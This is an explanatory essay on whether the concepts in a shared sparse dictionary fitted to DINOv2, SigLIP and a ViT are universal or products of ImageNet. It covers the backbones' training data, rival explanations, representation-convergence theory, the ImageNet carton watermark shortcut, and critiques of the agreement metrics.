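# Are the concepts in a shared sparse dictionary universal, or products of ImageNet?

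## What a shared sparse dictionary is and where ImageNet enters

A shared sparse dictionary is a single set of visual concepts fitted to the internal activity of several image models at once. Each entry stands for something that pictures may contain, such as the colour yellow, a dog's face or a bolt, and has the same number in every model. If entry 3,479 responds to animal snouts in one model, it should respond to them in the others. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, can use such a dictionary to avoid explaining every new model from scratch. They may also learn something about vision in general from concepts that models of different designs share.

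The best-known shared sparse dictionary is the Universal Sparse Autoencoder (USAE), which Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues fitted to three vision models in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A later method, *SPARC*, learns one code for models as different as DINO, which learns from images alone, and CLIP, which learns from images and their captions.

Every entry in the USAE's dictionary comes from ImageNet photographs, and the three models differed in their earlier exposure to ImageNet. A concept that all three share may be universal, meaning that it would recur in any capable vision model, whatever images that model was trained on. Or it may recur only because ImageNet influenced the models, the dictionary or both.

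### ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs and one of the most influential datasets in computer vision. Its creators took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for the nouns of each category, then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, to label the results. This procedure favours photographs of one nameable thing that somebody liked and posted online, and mostly excludes images such as X-rays, satellite images and blueprints.

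The name ImageNet refers to two datasets of very different size. *Training Convolutional Networks with Web Images* (2018) reports that the full database has up to 14 million images in almost 21,000 categories. Researchers usually call it ImageNet-21k or ImageNet-22k. The smaller dataset, ImageNet-1k, belongs to an annual contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reviews the contest's first five years. ImageNet-1k has 1,000 mutually exclusive classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, which researchers hold back for testing. People who describe a model as "trained on ImageNet" generally mean the 2012 edition of this smaller set.

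### Activations and sparse autoencoders

The model under study, called the backbone, is already trained and stays frozen throughout. Most current backbones are vision transformers, which cut an image into small square patches and compute a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each patch at every layer. An image 224 pixels on a side, cut into patches 16 pixels on a side, gives 196 activations per layer.

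Single numbers within an activation are often hard to interpret, because one number may rise for several unrelated kinds of content. On the account that motivates the method, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that tries to pull them apart. It rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set, the dictionary. The variety that Thasarathan and colleagues use, the TopK SAE, works in two lines:

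z = TopK(W(a − b))

â = zD

Here a is the activation, a vector of d numbers, and b is a learned offset. The encoder matrix W has one row for each of the m dictionary entries, so W(a − b) is a list of m scores. TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the others to zero. The result is the code z, which records the few entries that fire and how strongly. The decoder D is the dictionary itself, a set of m directions, each a vector of d numbers. The sum of these directions, weighted by the code, is â, an approximation of a. Training adjusts W, b and D to make â close to a over a large set of images. The dictionary normally has more entries than the activation has dimensions (m > d).

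Training finds the dictionary entries that best reconstruct the activations on the images supplied, and a person then names each entry by looking at the images that activate it. The dictionary has m entries and uses K of them per patch. Content that is rare in the images adds little to the total error, so training is less likely to give it an entry. For an SAE trained on ImageNet, this applies to content that is rare in ImageNet, even if it is common elsewhere.

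### How the Universal Sparse Autoencoder works

Thasarathan and colleagues extend this scheme to any number of backbones. Each backbone i has its own encoder and its own decoder Dᵢ, because activations in different models have different meanings and may have different lengths. The models share only the code. Position k in the code corresponds to row k of every decoder, and this common numbering makes the dictionary shared.

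1. A batch of images yields activations from every backbone: A₁, A₂, A₃.
2. The procedure picks one backbone i at random, and that backbone's encoder turns Aᵢ into a code Z.
3. Every decoder tries to rebuild its own backbone's activations from this one code, so that Âⱼ = ZDⱼ for each j.
4. The loss adds up the errors over all the backbones: L = Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − ZDⱼ‖.
5. The optimiser adjusts the encoder and decoder of backbone i and leaves the others alone.

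Suppose SigLIP, one of the three models, is drawn at a given step. Its encoder then has to produce a code from which the other two models' decoders can rebuild their own activations for the same patches, although the encoder never sees those activations. If the code works only for SigLIP, two of the three error terms stay large. Another model may be drawn at the next step, and its encoder is trained the same way. Over many steps, the encoders come to share a common numbering. Drawing one model at random is a compromise, because encoding with every model at every step takes too much memory, and training on one random pair of models at a time converged slowly.

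Earlier methods extracted units or concepts from each model separately and then searched for matches. The USAE builds the matching into the training, and Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge that their objective favours concepts that all the models represent well, since those reduce the total error most. That total includes only errors on the fitting images.

Thasarathan and colleagues used final-layer activations from three pretrained vision models in the timm library: DINOv2, SigLIP and a plain vision transformer (ViT). The dictionary has 6,144 entries, eight times the largest activation width among the three models, which is 768. To make the models comparable, they kept only the image patches and dropped the "class token", which summarises a whole image in DINOv2 and the ViT but doesn't exist in SigLIP. They also interpolated DINOv2's patches to the 16-pixel grid of the other two, and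 standardised each model's activations with a mean and spread estimated from 1,000 random training samples. They replaced the usual squared-error loss with an absolute-error one, which in their experience trained better and gave more interpretable concepts. Fitting used the ImageNet training set and took about three days on a single graphics card. They used the ImageNet validation set for the visualisations and the main measurements.

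### Three roles for images

A statement such as "the USAE depends on ImageNet" can mean three things, because images enter the work at three separate points.

Model-training images are those a backbone learned from before anyone fitted a dictionary to it. They influence which distinctions the backbone can make. Two networks that learned to tell ImageNet's many dog breeds apart may both develop a feature for muzzles because the class list makes such a feature useful.

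Dictionary-training images are the images whose activations the dictionary learns to reconstruct, and they determine which of a backbone's many distinctions receive an entry. A model may represent handwriting in fine detail, but if these images contain almost no handwriting, the dictionary does not need entries for that detail. An entry can also combine things that merely occur together in these images. Thasarathan and colleagues report an entry that fires on brown grass in photographs. When they used an optimiser to synthesise, for each model, a picture that makes the entry fire as strongly as possible, some of the pictures contained birds. They infer that animals also influence the entry. A collection in which birds often stand in dry grass would produce such a combination, but many collections of wildlife photographs would do the same, so the example does not show that ImageNet in particular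 is responsible.

Test images are the images used to measure agreement or reconstruction, and they limit what a good score can mean. For example, ImageNet's validation photographs are new to the dictionary but depict the same 1,000 classes as the training photographs.

The three choices are independent. Fitting a dictionary doesn't change the backbone, so one can change the fitting images without retraining a large model, as people have done for single-model SAEs. osunlp's *SAE-V*, a public collection of such SAEs, contains dictionaries for CLIP and DINOv2 whose names indicate that they were fitted to ImageNet-1k. It also has one for BioCLIP, a model specialised in living things, whose name includes that of the nature-photograph dataset iNat21. *A suite of vision sparse autoencoders* used images from LAION, a project that gathers captioned pictures from the web. In the USAE work, ImageNet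 supplied all the dictionary-training images and nearly all the test images; the exceptions, in an appendix, are a texture dataset and a dataset of celebrity faces. ImageNet's role in the model-training images is less clear and has to be checked for each backbone.

### What the three backbones learned from

Thasarathan and colleagues describe the ViT as a supervised classifier trained on ImageNet, and it is the only one of the three models they describe this way. They do not name the exact checkpoint, the file of trained weights. The description fits either a model trained only on the 1,000-class set or one also trained on the full database, and timm lists a separate group of models for a 12,000-class version. In any of these cases, the ViT learned from ImageNet's photographs and labels.

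DINOv2 is harder to classify. It learns without labels. A student network is given one crop of an image and trained to match the output of a teacher network given another crop, and also to fill in masked patches. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) built a dataset of 142,109,386 images for it called LVD-142M, and timm's DINOv2 checkpoints carry that dataset's name. It includes all 14,197,086 images of ImageNet-22k unchanged, which make up 10% of the total. Another 69%, just under 98 million images, were retrieved from a large pool of web images for their similarity to ImageNet pictures. The pipeline fetched four of the most similar images for each picture in ImageNet-22k and 32 for each training picture in ImageNet-1k. Oquab and colleagues chose the higher number to make the ImageNet-1k retrieval "a core part" of the dataset. Together, ImageNet-22k and the images retrieved by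 similarity to ImageNet make up 79% of DINOv2's training images.

The network that measured similarity between the pictures had itself been trained on ImageNet-22k. Before retrieval, the pipeline removed web images that were near-duplicates of pictures in the evaluation datasets, including ImageNet-1k, so the retrieved images share ImageNet's subjects and style but are not copies of its pictures. The remaining fifth of LVD-142M comes from specialised collections of landmarks, street scenes, aircraft, food and other subjects, or from web images that resemble them. One of these collections is the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD), which Thasarathan and colleagues later use as a test from outside ImageNet.

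This selection affected the model. Oquab and colleagues trained the same large network on LVD-142M and, for comparison, on 142 million images drawn at random from the same web source. A simple classifier trained on the frozen features reached 85.8% on ImageNet-1k with the curated images and 83.3% with the random ones. On ImageNet-A, a set of deliberately difficult photographs, the figures were 73.9% and 59.4%. Accuracy does not reveal which concepts differ, but the gap on ImageNet-A is too wide to treat the curation as neutral. The DINOv2 in the USAE has a width of at most 768, so it must be one of the small versions, which Oquab and colleagues trained to reproduce the outputs of this large network.

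SigLIP has the weakest tie to ImageNet. It learns by judging whether each possible pairing of an image and a caption in a batch belongs together. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, trained it on the English part of WebLI, a private Google dataset, and used ImageNet only to test it. Some of their side experiments start from an already trained ViT, but the scaled-up models they released were trained from scratch on WebLI. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), who introduced WebLI in *PaLI*, report that it holds about 10 billion images and 12 billion accompanying texts in 109 languages. They removed near-duplicates of the images in 68 common vision datasets, including the training splits, which shrank the collection by only 0.36%. ImageNet is popular enough that it is probably among the 68, in which case few of its photographs can have reached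 SigLIP.

| Backbone | How it learns | Images it learned from | Relation to ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | From class labels | ImageNet, exact version unstated | Direct, labels included |
| DINOv2 | From images alone | LVD-142M, 142 million images | 10% ImageNet-22k itself, 69% web images retrieved for their likeness to ImageNet |
| SigLIP | From images and captions | English part of WebLI | None intended |

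Not all the models were trained on ImageNet. The ViT was. DINOv2 was trained on a larger dataset that included ImageNet-22k, and most of the other images in it were chosen to resemble ImageNet. SigLIP was not trained on ImageNet. However, Thasarathan and colleagues examined all three models through a dictionary fitted to ImageNet.

ImageNet can also influence models through design choices, though more weakly than through training data, because developers very often choose their recipes by ImageNet accuracy. Oquab and colleagues tracked ImageNet-1k accuracy as they added components to DINOv2 one at a time. Zhai and colleagues report ImageNet accuracy throughout, including in the comparison they used to set the starting value of a term in SigLIP's loss. A few dozen design decisions contain far less information about a dataset than a million photographs do, so they could hardly give a model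 a concept of bottle caps, but they could make otherwise unrelated models a little more alike in what they do well.

### The concern

In their abstract, Thasarathan and colleagues describe the dictionary as capturing factors common "across different tasks, architectures, and datasets". "Datasets" can refer only to the data used to train the backbones, since the dictionary itself was trained on one dataset. The limitations they list are sensitivity to training settings, the restriction to the final layer and a small share of entries that nobody can interpret, but not the choice of ImageNet. On the project page, *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), they say that ImageNet was the only training source, and they take the dictionary's performance on other datasets as a sign that limited data can be enough.

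A sceptic could argue that the shared concepts are products of ImageNet. Every dictionary entry was learned by helping to reconstruct activations on ImageNet photographs, and training favoured entries that did so for all three models. One of those models was trained on ImageNet's own categories, and another learned mostly from ImageNet and pictures chosen for their similarity to it. The main measurements also used ImageNet photographs. Under these conditions, one would expect many entries to fire in all three models and look meaningful to people, even if the models agreed only about the sort of picture ImageNet contains. Several of the published examples, including dog faces, the open jaws of animals, bottle caps and bolts, do seem typical of ImageNet.

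Other published examples, such as yellow, blue and curves, have no obvious link to any particular class list, and almost any collection of photographs would contain them. SigLIP is a more serious problem for the sceptic. When an entry fires on the same patches in SigLIP and in the ViT, shared training photographs are a poor explanation, because the two models had few or none in common. The sceptic has to argue instead that Flickr photographs loosely resemble web photographs in general, or that the match comes from the dictionary and the images used to fit it.

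## Rival explanations of a shared concept and what each predicts

When a dictionary entry for animal snouts fires on the same patches in SigLIP, DINOv2 and the ViT, at least five explanations are possible. They predict different results from changing one factor while holding the others fixed.

### Five explanations

The simplest explanation of a shared concept is the structure of the visual world. Snouts look alike, and detecting them helps a model tell animals from furniture. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points to statistical properties that many classes of images share, such as sparsity and structure at several scales. If this explanation is right, models trained on a different set of photographs should still learn the snout concept, provided the new photographs contain snouts. A model trained only on satellite images would have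 no snout concept, but that wouldn't show that the concept is a product of ImageNet. A fair test needs images of the same things, selected by different people in a different way.

A second possibility is that the models learned from the same images, or from images selected in the same way. They would then pick up the same accidental patterns, such as which objects tend to appear together. Retraining one model with the same objective on images without the pattern behind a concept should make that model lose the concept, while the others keep it.

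Models may also share a concept because they have the same objective or label set. Simon and colleagues describe neural collapse, in which a classifier's last hidden layer gathers the images of each class around a single point, with these points equally far from one another. Theorists have derived this arrangement from the standard classification loss combined with weight decay, a mild penalty on large weights. Two classifiers with the same number of classes can therefore share this geometry whatever their classes depict. Different objectives can also make models less alike. *SwordBench* (2026) overlaid photographs with the name of a wrong class, such as "church". The text misled CLIP and SigLIP but affected DINOv2 too little to be a serious problem, and the suggested reason is that DINOv2 never learned from text. Testing whether shared labels make models alike requires changing the labels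 while keeping the images. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, using pictures that contain both a shape and a digit and training one network to name the shape and another to name the digit.

The match may instead come from the images used to fit and test the dictionary. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes generally that a representation depends on both the trained model and the data fed into it, so the models alone are unlikely to explain why representations align. If the dictionary images are responsible, refitting the dictionary on other photographs should remove or change the entry.

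Finally, the dictionary's training loss may create the match. The USAE could assign loosely related features from two models to the same dictionary entry because doing so lowers the total error. If so, separate dictionaries, fitted to each model and matched afterwards, would not contain that pair.

| Explanation | Change only this | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the visual world | Remove the thing itself from the images, whatever their source | The concept disappears; it survives the changes below |
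| Model-training images | Train one backbone on differently selected images of the same things | That backbone loses the concept |
| Objective or label set | Keep the images and change what the backbone has to predict | The concept weakens or splits differently |
| Dictionary-training and test images | Refit or retest on other images, with frozen backbones | The entry disappears, or its agreement falls |
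| The dictionary's loss | Fit each model's dictionary separately and match afterwards | The entry has no counterpart |

The three USAE backbones are all vision transformers, and this shared architecture complicates all of these comparisons. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models using CKA, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. Models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. These results are for text, but they show that networks can arrange inputs very similarly before any training.

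### Why universality comes in degrees

More than one explanation can be true of the same dictionary entry. A snout concept may exist because snouts are real, and also because ImageNet's photographs, its class list and a dictionary fitted to it all favour dogs. Removing any one of these influences might weaken the concept, and removing two might eliminate it. An experiment that changes one factor can show that the factor matters, but not that the others don't.

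A claim that a concept is universal should state which systems it covers. The concept may recur in all models trained on ImageNet, in all models trained on photographs that people took and posted online, or even in anything that sees, including systems trained on X-rays and the visual systems of animals. Even a match between SigLIP and the ViT is only weak evidence about vision in general, because both learned from pictures that people chose to put on the web.

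*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) turns this into a general claim. An organism's "umwelt" is the world as it perceives it; a bee, for instance, sees ultraviolet but not red. On this hypothesis, a network's architecture, training data and objective similarly shape what it represents, so some systems will share some representations, but more capacity or data will not erase the differences.

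Experiments on adversarially robust models, which resist small deliberate changes to their inputs, are consistent with this explanation. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) confirmed that such models grow more alike on ImageNet-1k as their robustness increases. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, only one of their four similarity measures correlated significantly with robustness for ordinary images. They concluded that neural networks show "partial universality" in specific settings. They tested each model on images from the dataset it was trained on, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training images from that of the test images.

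### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known argument for expecting universal concepts comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks with different objectives, data and even modalities are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, the training data are the shadows.

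Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures towards convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so each added task or data point narrows the options. Larger models are more likely to be able to express the best available representation. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to strengthen with size. The argument from tasks is weakest for ImageNet classifiers, since Huh and colleagues give ImageNet classification as an example of a single-task objective, which constrains a representation less than training on many tasks does. They also found that CLIP's alignment with language models fell after fine-tuning on ImageNet classification.

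"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models on photographs from Places-365, a dataset of scenes. It measured agreement between two models by counting how many of each image's nearest neighbours they shared. Models that did well on a broad set of vision tasks agreed with one another more than weak models did. Because the models differ in architecture, objective and training data all at once, this trend is compatible with several of the explanations above.

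Huh and colleagues also give a proof for an idealised world. The world is a series of discrete events, and each kind of observation, such as an image or a sentence, corresponds one-to-one with an event. A contrastive learner, which is trained to tell observations that occur close together from randomly paired ones, then arrives at a representation f with

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant

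The left side is the inner product of two representations, which measures their similarity. The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information of a and b, which is high when they occur together more often than by chance. Because observations match events one-to-one, these probabilities are the same for images, sentences and the events themselves, so learners trained on any of them arrive at the same similarities.

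The probabilities in this formula are those of the learner's training data. If a tenth of the observations in one collection show dry grass, a tenth show birds, and the two are unrelated, then one pair in a hundred joins grass with a bird and the mutual information is zero. In a second collection, whose makers favored wildlife photographs, the figure might be five in a hundred, which gives log 5, or about 1.6. Contrastive learners trained on the two collections would converge on different representations, each correct for its own data. The proof therefore supports universality across datasets only if the datasets sample the world with the same probabilities.

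Huh and colleagues argue that models come to share concepts because larger, more diverse datasets capture more of the same reality. This is more plausible for SigLIP's billions of web images than for ImageNet-1k, although web images are also a selection. They expect the biases of larger models to "more accurately reflect the data's biases", which implies that models trained on similarly biased data could also converge on those biases. Their most persuasive evidence is that colour representations learned from co-occurrence in CIFAR-10 images and from co-occurrence in text both came close to the layout of human colour perception. This supports the view that dictionary entries such as yellow and blue are universal, but it is weak evidence about entries such as bottle caps.

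"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" acknowledges other limits. Its proof fails when observations lose information, special-purpose systems may rely on shortcuts, and researchers' shared preferences may make models more alike. Alignment between vision and language models reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and the paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or real difference.

Work from 2026 has narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected similarity scores for the agreement that remains when the pairing of inputs is shuffled. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), after this correction the growth of global similarity with model size largely disappeared, while agreement about nearest neighbours kept growing. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply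 that the correction can remove the global trend because it was applied to the best score over many layers. They consider global convergence an open question and note that the original hypothesis claims much more than neighbour overlap can establish. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) proposes more modestly that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. For models trained on ImageNet, that would include the Flickr users and search terms behind the images.

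### What identifiability theory guarantees

A separate line of theory asks when two trained networks must have equivalent representations. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that assign a probability to each possible answer y for an input x:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Here f(x) is the representation of the input, g(y) is a vector for the answer, and the sum runs over all candidate answers y′. Ordinary classifiers, many language models and some self-supervised image models have this form. According to the theorem, if two such models give identical probabilities, their representations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation A, so f′(x) = A f(x).

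The proof is short. Take two answers, y₁ and y₂, and divide their probabilities, which cancels the sum. Because the models agree on this ratio, taking logarithms gives

(g′(y₁) − g′(y₂))·f′(x) = (g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x)

Each pair of answers gives one such linear equation. If the representation has M dimensions, M pairs give enough equations to solve for f′ in terms of f, provided their difference vectors are linearly independent. This requirement is called the diversity condition, and it means a classifier needs at least M + 1 classes. ImageNet-1k has enough classes for a 768-dimensional representation, the widest in the USAE. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, enough for only nine dimensions.

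Under these conditions, a shared dictionary must exist. If a code z and a dictionary D reconstruct one model's activations as zD, then the same code with the dictionary DAᵀ reconstructs the other's equally well. This works for any D, including one whose entries mean nothing to a person. Successful sharing therefore follows from the two models computing the same thing, and isn't evidence that the entries match real divisions in the world.

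The theorem doesn't extend to models trained on different data. It requires models to assign the same probabilities to the same answers, and Roeder and colleagues describe the resulting representations as "learned on the same data distribution". An object classifier and a scene classifier choose among different answers, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It also doesn't apply to the USAE's three backbones, which don't share a prediction task. Finally, the theorem covers only the representation that feeds directly into the output. In a ViT classifier that is usually the class token, which the USAE excludes.

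Roeder and colleagues' experiments stay within these bounds. On CIFAR-10, pairs of self-supervised networks became more linearly similar as data and network width increased, and four sizes of the language model GPT-2 were more similar in the last layer than in earlier ones. Roeder and colleagues warn that the theorem could apply equally to biased representations, "fixed" for particular datasets. A concept that reflects a quirk of ImageNet would be as reproducible as one that reflects a genuine regularity, provided it helped with the predictions.

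*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) notes that Roeder and colleagues relate two learned representations to each other, whereas identifiability theory usually relates a learned representation to the true factors behind the data. Simon and colleagues cite several newer results of this second, stronger kind, but these hold at the global optimum of training and under assumptions about how the data arose.

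Even on one dataset, real models only approximate the theorem's conditions, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this may not be enough to make their representations similar. They rearranged the clusters of classes in one model, then lengthened the answer vectors to make both models more confident. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the linear correlation between the representations stayed near zero. A similar rearrangement occurred in practice when a CIFAR-10 network was retrained. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in the first network, but between automobiles and horses in the second. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, yet the correlation between their representations was only 0.55.

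These CIFAR-10 networks had two-dimensional representations, an extreme case, and wider networks agreed more in synthetic tests. Nielsen and colleagues also devised a stricter distance between models' probabilities that does limit how far the models' representations can differ. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves a related bound using the models' logits, the scores from which they compute probabilities. Both results still concern models that give nearly the same answers. Nielsen and colleagues observe that representations also often seem robust to a change of dataset, but leave the explanation to future work.

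### The carton watermark

Many ImageNet models share a feature with a well-documented origin in the data. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that many training photographs in ImageNet's "carton" class have a watermark across the middle, in Chinese characters, that names carton factories or people to contact there. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, showed that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, relied on the watermark to recognise cartons. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has this watermark, and the network's accuracy on them was 48%, compared with 76% over all classes.

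Others had already found the same behavior in an older network, VGG16. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes that finding and adds that carton photographs often also have a web address or a date in the bottom-right corner. Models probably never learned to use these marks, because the usual preprocessing crops out the corners.

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues put a transparent Chinese watermark on every ImageNet validation image. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 percentage points across the models in their main comparison, while accuracy on cartons rose by 26.7. Every model in that comparison showed both effects, including these:

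| Model | Images it learned from | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Change in carton accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k, with labels | −26.7 | +40 |
| MoCo v3 | ImageNet-1k, labels only for the last layer | −20.7 | +44 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1k, with labels | −6.2 | +34 |
| CLIP, original | CLIP's own web images and captions | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP, LAION-400M | 400 million web images and captions | −4.9 | +12 |
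| CLIP, LAION-2B | 2 billion web images and captions | −3.6 | +16 |

The CLIP models are the informative ones, because they classified images by comparing them with class names and had no layer fitted to ImageNet. Li and colleagues found such watermarks on carton photographs in LAION too. They conjecture that the association comes from the web, where Chinese factories advertise cartons. The evidence is weaker for CLIP than for the ImageNet models. The validation set contains only 50 cartons, so a 12-point rise in accuracy means six more correct answers. On those photographs, the average probability of "carton" rose by less than 2 points for the original CLIP, 12 to 14 for the LAION versions and 42 for ResNet-50.

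In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) tested 20 networks pretrained on ImageNet by adding watermarks of random characters to 998 images. All the networks were sensitive to Chinese watermarks, and the affected classes included monitors, brooms, aprons and safes. In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 class outputs responded. Latin letters, Hindi characters and numerals had weaker effects, mostly on classes where you would expect writing, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Individual features in the layer before the output also detected the Chinese text, so the problem was not confined to the class outputs. When Bykov and colleagues froze one network's features and trained a new last layer on them for another object dataset, the new classes were also sensitive to Chinese text. Dropping the most sensitive 0.5% of the features reduced this sensitivity considerably.

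ImageNet has other shortcuts besides the watermark. Li and colleagues found that ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 69 points when they replaced the textures of objects with those of other images, and by 5 points when they gave objects random backgrounds. Training designed to reduce reliance on texture increased reliance on the watermark.

A shared dictionary fitted to several of these ImageNet models could well contain an entry for Chinese watermarks. The entry would fire on the same patches in each model, help reconstruct all their activations and be easy to name. It would also work on new photographs, since the detectors respond to characters that never appeared on a carton. We could not tell from this agreement between models whether the entry came from the visual world, the training images or the class list. The CLIP results show that a model not trained on ImageNet can learn the same association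 from the web, so even the label "dataset-induced" is a matter of degree.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) explains that shortcuts cannot in general be identified without outside information, because two causal models can fit the same training distribution but differ on which feature will remain reliable on other data. For the carton watermark, that information came from reading the Chinese text, noticing that the watermark was missing from the validation photographs, adding it to other images and searching a second dataset.

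## How agreement between models is measured, and how much the method creates

The carton watermark shows that agreement between models isn't enough to determine where a concept came from. It still matters how strongly the models agree, and how much of that agreement results from how the dictionary was trained.

### Firing entropy and co-firing

An entry fires in a backbone when its value in that backbone's code exceeds a small threshold. Thasarathan and colleagues ran the three backbones on ImageNet's validation photographs, with each encoder choosing its own entries, and counted the patches on which each entry fired. Call these counts F₁, F₂ and F₃, one for each model. Firing entropy measures how evenly the fires are spread:

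pᵢ = Fᵢ / (F₁ + F₂ + F₃)

FE = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3

Dividing by log 3 scales the result to between 0 and 1, where 0 means the entry fires in only one model and 1 means it fires equally often in all three.

An entry that fires equally often in two models and never in the third has shares of ½, ½ and 0, so its entropy is log 2 / log 3 = 0.63. The entropies of the USAE's entries peak at 1, with over 1,000 of the 6,144 entries, and again at about 0.6. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute the second peak to concepts that favour two of the three models, which is consistent with the 0.63. However, an entry with 80% of its firings in one model and 10% in each of the others has an entropy of 0.58, so the peak may also include such entries. Few entries score below 0.2.

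Entropy ignores which patches an entry fires on. Suppose an entry fires on 1,000 patches of dog in the ViT, 1,000 patches of sky in DINOv2 and 1,000 patches of lettering in SigLIP. Its entropy is 1, although it has a different meaning in each model. Thasarathan and colleagues take the peak at 1 as confirmation of a "strongly universal concept space", but entropy may already be high before training. The USAE's encoders include batch normalisation, which rescales each entry's scores to a common mean and spread, so before training each entry should be about equally likely to fire in every model. Training can change this, but without a comparison we don't know how many entries would have an entropy near 1 anyway.

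The co-fire proportion does depend on the patches. If C is the number of patches on which an entry fires in all three models, its proportion for model i is

CFPᵢ = C / Fᵢ

For the entry that fires on dogs, sky and lettering, C and all three proportions are 0. If the three sets of 1,000 patches had 300 in common, each proportion would be 0.3.

On ImageNet, the average co-firing proportion was 0.266 for DINOv2, 0.326 for the ViT and 0.344 for SigLIP. So when a concept fires in one model, it usually fails to fire on the same patch in at least one of the other two. The roughly 100 concepts that contribute most to reconstruction co-fire much more often, 50 to 80% of the time, and the proportion declines gradually after that. The dictionary seems to have a core of concepts that the models largely share and many others on which they agree only occasionally.

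How impressive these figures are depends on how often an entry fires. If an entry fires on 1% of patches in each of two unrelated models, the proportion expected by chance is 1% × 1%, or 0.0001. An average near 0.3 is far above that, but an entry that fires on half of all patches in each model would reach 0.25 by chance. Some of the highest-energy concepts, such as yellow and blue, cover broad regions of many photographs, so their high co-firing may be partly due to their frequency.

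Thasarathan and colleagues infer from DINOv2's lower average that SigLIP and the ViT share more concepts with each other than with DINOv2. The measure doesn't support this, because a co-fire requires all three models. For any one entry, each model's proportion is the same co-fire count, C, divided by how often that model fires, so the proportions differ only because the models fire at different rates. A concept that SigLIP and the ViT share perfectly but DINOv2 lacks would score 0. Counting co-fires separately for each pair of models would test the claim.

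### Why important concepts look universal

The measure of importance in the USAE work is energy. For an entry with direction D and average activation z̄ over all patches,

Energy = ‖z̄D‖²

The average includes patches where the entry doesn't fire. If the entry fires on a fraction q of patches, with average strength s when it does, then z̄ = qs and the energy is q²s²‖D‖², so an entry that fires twice as often at the same strength has four times the energy.

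Thasarathan and colleagues plotted energy against the number of co-fires and found a correlation of 0.63 over all entries and 0.89 over those with at least 1,000 co-fires. They conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal, one of the headline results on their project page. But the number of co-fires also rises with firing frequency. If two entries of equal strength both co-fire 30% of the time, but one fires on 1% of patches and the other on 2%, the second has twice as many co-fires and four times the energy, although the models agree on both equally well. A dictionary of such entries would show a strong correlation between importance and "universality" even if importance had no link to agreement.

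The decline in the co-fire *proportion* from high-energy to low-energy concepts is better evidence, since dividing by the number of fires removes most of this effect, though not the chance agreement among entries that fire very often. Comparing entries that fire equally often would be fairer still, and would avoid penalizing concepts for being rare. A bolt detector, for example, might be indispensable on the few patches that show bolts and still have very low energy.

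### Reconstructing one model from another

The fourth measure asks how well the code from one model predicts another model's activations. If A is the matrix of a target model's activations, Â its reconstruction from the source model's code, and Ā the average activation, then

R² = 1 − ‖A − Â‖² / ‖A − Ā‖²

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and predicting the average for every patch scores 0. A negative score means the reconstruction is worse than predicting the average.

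Thasarathan and colleagues report that reconstruction is most accurate from a model's own activations and that every cross-model score is positive. On the validation photographs, their shared dictionary reaches an R² of 0.77 for DINOv2, 0.61 for SigLIP and 0.59 for the ViT, apparently for reconstruction within each model. Separate dictionaries for the same models averaged about 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, so sharing a dictionary slightly reduces accuracy for each model.

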